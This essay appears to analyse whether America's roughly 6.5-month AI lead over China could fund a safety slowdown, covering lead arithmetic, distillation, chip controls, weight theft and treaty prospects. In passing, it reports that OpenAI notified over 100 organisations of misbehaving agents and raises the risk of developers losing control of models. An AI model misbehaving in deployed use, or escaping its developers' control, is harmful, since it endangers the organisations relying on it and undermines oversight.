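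At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said America couldn't slow down because its adversaries were building the same technology "at a similar pace", according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises a passage from his September essay, which argues instead that democracies can slow down, but only by as much as their companies lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down by more, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei thinks the projects would then take the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and that if they got through safely, China could dominate democracies militarily.

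The essay also urged Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking tools out of Chinese hands and to act against smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The time gained would go into testing, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and more reliable operations (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

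### How long the lead lasts

Let L be the lead, in months of the leader's normal progress. The follower moves at speed v and the leader slows down to speed u, where 1 is the leader's normal speed. The gap then shrinks by v − u each month, so the lead lasts

L / (v − u) months

If the leader wants to keep a margin of m months, it has (L − m) / (v − u) months. The best Chinese models were roughly 6.5 months behind in late 2026, which gives these results:

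| Follower's speed (v) | Leader's speed (u) | Months until the lead is gone | Months until a three-month lead is left | Delay to the frontier by the time the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (full stop) | 6.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 13 | 7 | 6.5 months |
| 0.5 | 0 (full stop) | 13 | 7 | 13 months |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 26 | 14 | 19.5 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No limit | No limit | Half a month more every month |

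The last column shows how far the leader falls behind its normal schedule. If the follower continues at full speed, this is 6.5 months however the leader spreads the slowdown. Running at half speed lasts twice as long as a full stop but delays dangerous models by the same amount. Half speed may still be the better choice, because it gives safety researchers 13 months to work and somewhat newer models to study.

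A 6.5-month lead therefore can't provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants unless the followers also slow down. In his example from 2025, using six months of a two-year lead leaves 18 months, but using six months of the actual 6.5-month lead leaves two weeks.

If the leader and the follower normally move at the same speed, the leader can use up its lead only once, because working normally won't restore it. If the follower moves at half the leader's speed, a leader that had used up its whole lead could regain a lead of 6.5 months by working normally for 13 months.

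The 6.5-month lead over China is the lead of American developers as a group. In September 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.8 points on Epoch AI's scale. If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI would close that gap in about three weeks at the frontier's usual pace. American companies can use the lead over China only if they slow down together, so premise 6 is of little use without premise 4 or 5.

### Followers that copy the leader

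The follower's speed depends partly on the leader's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, compares Chinese developers to a cyclist drafting behind another to save effort. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, learn which methods have already worked, read about new techniques, and buy the same training data months later for much less money. Some of what they know may come from spies.

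The article estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation. It relies on a calculation by the Institute for Progress (IFP), which found that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP thought this should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about half.

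A compute ratio of 16 is four doublings, so a 13-month lead comes to 3.25 months per doubling. The earlier lag formula would give 24 months for the same ratio, at least partly because it leaves out the growth of the follower's own stock of chips.

IFP's estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese developers depends heavily on the ratio of 16. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that one leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. At 3.25 months per doubling, that ratio gives a lead of about six months. This is roughly the actual gap, so distillation would have done almost nothing to narrow it. The two ratios may compare different groups of companies. Until someone reconciles them, the claim that a pause would deprive Chinese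 developers of half their progress is a plausible guess.

Copying should also be more useful for catching up than for getting ahead. During a pause, Chinese developers could keep learning from the American models already on sale, so their speed might stay close to 1 for most of the 6.5 months. Once they caught up, they would have nothing left to copy. Parrack estimates that an American developer with 3.5 times the compute does research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one when their models are equally good. That puts the Chinese developer's speed at about 0.53, close to the lower rows of the table.

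On Parrack's figures, an American developer that let a Chinese one catch up would regain its 6.5-month lead about 14 months after returning to full speed. Losing the lead may therefore be temporary, but it could still matter a great deal if the critical models arrive during those 14 months.

American developers could also give Chinese developers less to learn from, without slowing their own research, by waiting longer to release finished models. ChinaTalk estimates that holding each model for an extra six months of safety tests would deprive Chinese developers of about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the real gap might stay the same or even grow. But the article acknowledges that this wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities. Release delays give testers more time, but they do nothing to prevent a loss of control inside the company.

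### Safeguards, chips and theft

The United States can also try to slow the followers directly. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users. ChinaTalk cites early evidence from Anthropic that this and other safeguards cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%. It also reports that the rate at which OpenAI's testers could recover hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both figures come from the companies that built the safeguards.

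Safeguards against copying work least well for coding. A model that edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer has to show the customer its actions, and a copier can train a model on those actions without seeing the reasoning behind them. Most AI research is software work, so coding is the skill that would let a follower automate its own research. Safeguards could therefore widen the measured gap in general but leave it narrow in coding, the skill that matters most for a race.

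Tighter chip controls slow the follower, but by less than the number of lost chips might suggest. At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, halving Chinese developers' compute would put them about three months further behind. American developers would lose a similar amount of time if they gave up half of theirs. This is why ChinaTalk expects a cap on American compute to eliminate a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

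Enforcement has political limits too. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that Washington has held back from harsher measures against smuggling and distillation partly because Beijing can restrict rare earths, which American missiles and drones need. American data centres also depend on Chinese components.

A model's weights are a file, so a Chinese developer could end the lead in a day by stealing the best American ones, whatever chips it had for training. Parrack therefore calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can close the gap by stealing or copying, and notes that developers aren't on track to protect themselves against a state. He thinks a slowdown would give them time to improve their security. But weights stolen at the start of a pause would stay at the frontier until the pause ended, so a government that planned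 to use the lead to pause would be wise to secure the laboratories first.

### A fixed lag when progress speeds up

The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's scale, so a lag of 6.5 months equals about 7.6 points. Suppose AI starts to do much of the research and the leader's pace doubles to 28 points a year. If the follower's pace also doubles, but only once its models reach the level at which the leader sped up, it will stay 6.5 months behind. The gap will still grow to about 15 points, well over half the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

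The follower might instead speed up at the same time as the leader, perhaps by using American models for its research. Then the gap stays at 7.6 points, and the follower can close it in a little over three months, half the 6.5 months a government might have counted on.

A wide gap in capability makes the lead more valuable to its holder, and so harder to give up. It could also frighten the other side. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AI as generally capable as humans, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. He doubts that a large lead only provides a margin of safety. Anyone who wants a bigger lead to slow down safely has to take this danger into account, especially because Beijing could not see the slowdown without inspections.

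### What safety rules would cost

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI risk, estimated how much American safety laws would reduce the country's lead. He assumed that America had ten times China's compute and that this gave it a lead of one to two years.

He then estimated the cost of complying with the laws under discussion, mainly SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The main expense is testing whether a model could help cause mass casualties. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, have annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million, so he allowed $25 million for a large company. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would be at most about 0.1% of the total. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity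 and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1%. He added another 1% for likely future requirements, such as outside audits. Together, these would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8 times.

His compute ratio still looks reasonable. Parrack puts the ratio at 9 for late 2026, within a wide range of other estimates. The lead of one to two years overstated the gap between models, since Chinese developers have trailed by about seven months, but it is close to the 13 months that IFP would expect without copying. The conclusion still holds with these corrections, because at 3.25 months per doubling, a 2% rise in training costs uses up about three days of lead.

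Alexander's figures don't carry over to the proposals of late 2026, because those would take time rather than money. If every American developer matched the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November, the delay would use up about a fifth of a 6.5-month lead. A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor could use up 30% to 46% of the lead with each generation if research stopped during the wait, but research would continue, so the loss would be smaller. Still, Alexander's figures can't show that a binding limit on speed would use up little of the lead, and he didn't claim that they could. He expected that rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially might come later, perhaps when China had solved its chip shortage.

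His comparison with chip sales holds up better. He cites IFP's estimate that approving the chip sales then under discussion would cut America's advantage in newly added compute from 10–30 times to about two times. At the same rate, a fall from ten times to two is equivalent to losing about 7.5 months, which is more than the whole lead in late 2026. Safety testing would take days off the lead, so concern about China is a stronger reason to oppose these sales than to oppose testing.

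Alexander also argues that safety rules could lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased weights, and safety advocates want location checks on chips, which would make smuggling harder.

### Slowing down alone, with China, or not at all

| Plan | Time gained | What it depends on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States slows down alone, within its lead | About 6.5 months if followers keep their speed, more if they lose it | A rule for all American developers | Theft, or a lead smaller than it looked |
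| The United States and China slow down together | As long as both keep the agreement | Inspections, and terms that Beijing accepts | Secret development |
| Nobody slows down | None | Nothing | An accident at full speed |

The United States could slow its own AI development by law, without having to trust China. Parrack thinks this might reduce the overall pace only slightly. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and had to notify more than 100 organisations of misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these problems. This is a fair point about one careless developer, but it is weak evidence that the whole industry would progress as fast under a mandatory slowdown.

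The larger weakness of slowing down alone is that it makes only American models safer. Chinese developers still reach every dangerous level at about the time they would have anyway. In his 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, which would help if those methods were good and Chinese developers chose to spend money on them. He also expects carefully built AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. That might be true of cyberattacks, where a defender with a better model can find the flaws first. It is harder to see how a safe American model would stop a Chinese developer from losing control of its own model.

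An agreement with China would deal with that risk, and could gain more time than the lead itself. Amodei was sceptical in 2025. He thought two rival powers would stop only if there were overwhelming evidence that AI threatened them both, and that ordinary treaties might make things 10% safer. IFP recommends using the official dialogue between the two governments to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of checking compliance. Preparing those checks takes time regardless of the political situation. A lasting agreement would probably also have to limit new chips, as Gan's example of two countries suggested.

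Continuing at full speed preserves the lead for later, which is sensible if the most dangerous models are still several years away. A country that did this could use its 6.5 months when they would help most. But it would have to recognise the right moment and then stop, probably when its models had become much more profitable and more useful to its armed forces.

These plans can be combined. The United States could slow AI development while it is still ahead and use those months to negotiate. It would know before the lead ran out whether Beijing was interested.

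### Whether to ease the controls for the sake of an agreement

People who want an international slowdown disagree about the chip controls, and some would ease them. China's government sees the country's past weakness as the result of falling behind technologically, so it is unlikely to sign a deal that leaves it permanently behind. An acceptable deal would have to let China catch up or set the same limit for both countries, and the larger America's lead, the more America would have to give up. The main nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War came after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States. On this view, the controls anger Beijing and make an equal deal harder for Washington to accept.

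Beijing's reaction to Amodei's essay fits this account. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, and that Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly blames the aggressive American approach for disrupting progress towards a global safety framework. But public statements don't reveal what terms China would accept in private, and a government that wants more chips has good reason to say that the controls are an obstacle to agreement.

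Others would keep the controls because slowing China gives America more time to slow down alone if negotiations fail. America could also offer to lift them in a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China won't accept permanent second place, but concludes that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade unless Beijing agrees to a mutual slowdown. Amodei wants to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". A threat works only if the other side can end it by agreeing, but Amodei's wording includes no offer to relax anything.

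The disagreement is over whether easing the controls would raise the chance of an agreement enough to make up for a shorter lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement would give 24 months for safety work. With the controls in place, there is a 10% chance of an agreement, and otherwise America has only its 6.5-month lead to use for that work. The expected time is 0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 6.5, or about 8 months. If easing the controls shrank the lead to one month, it would have to raise the chance of an agreement to about 32% to give the same expected time. That is a lot to expect from chip sales, especially when Beijing has been turning away some of the chips it may already buy.

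The case for keeping the controls as insurance against failed negotiations depends on America being willing to use its lead for safety. If it never would, the controls have no benefit when negotiations fail, and easing them is better if that raises the chance of an agreement even slightly above 10%.

### Who would spend the lead

The American government has shown little sign of being willing to use part of its lead for a slowdown. Trump called the push for one a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America, The Korea Times reported. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, adds that European governments also said halting AI was not an option. Amodei has called for a slowdown, but his September essay also called for a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV. Those positions are consistent only if somebody is then willing to use part of that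 lead to slow down.

Companies used China as an argument against regulation long before the chip controls existed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that limits on technology such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

Anthropic is the strongest example for the other side, since it has asked for a lead and has also given up some time. Chhabra testified to the Senate for the company in December 2025 and called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He wanted the government to extend the lead as well as keep it (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic has since suggested that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. With a 24-month lead, America could stop for a year and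 still be a year ahead, which is close to what Amodei described in 2025.

Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and the six-week delay in November is a public example. He admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he still rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. So even the developer most in favour of giving up some of its lead has offered a delay of only weeks, when its lead over its nearest American rival was also only weeks long.

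A larger lead over China would make it easier for Congress to order all American developers to slow down, and Congress could write the terms in advance. A statute could say, for instance, that when a model passes a given danger threshold, every American developer must pause its training runs for three months, provided that the nearest Chinese developer is at least six months behind. By passing it, legislators who voted for chip controls to gain time would commit themselves to using that time.
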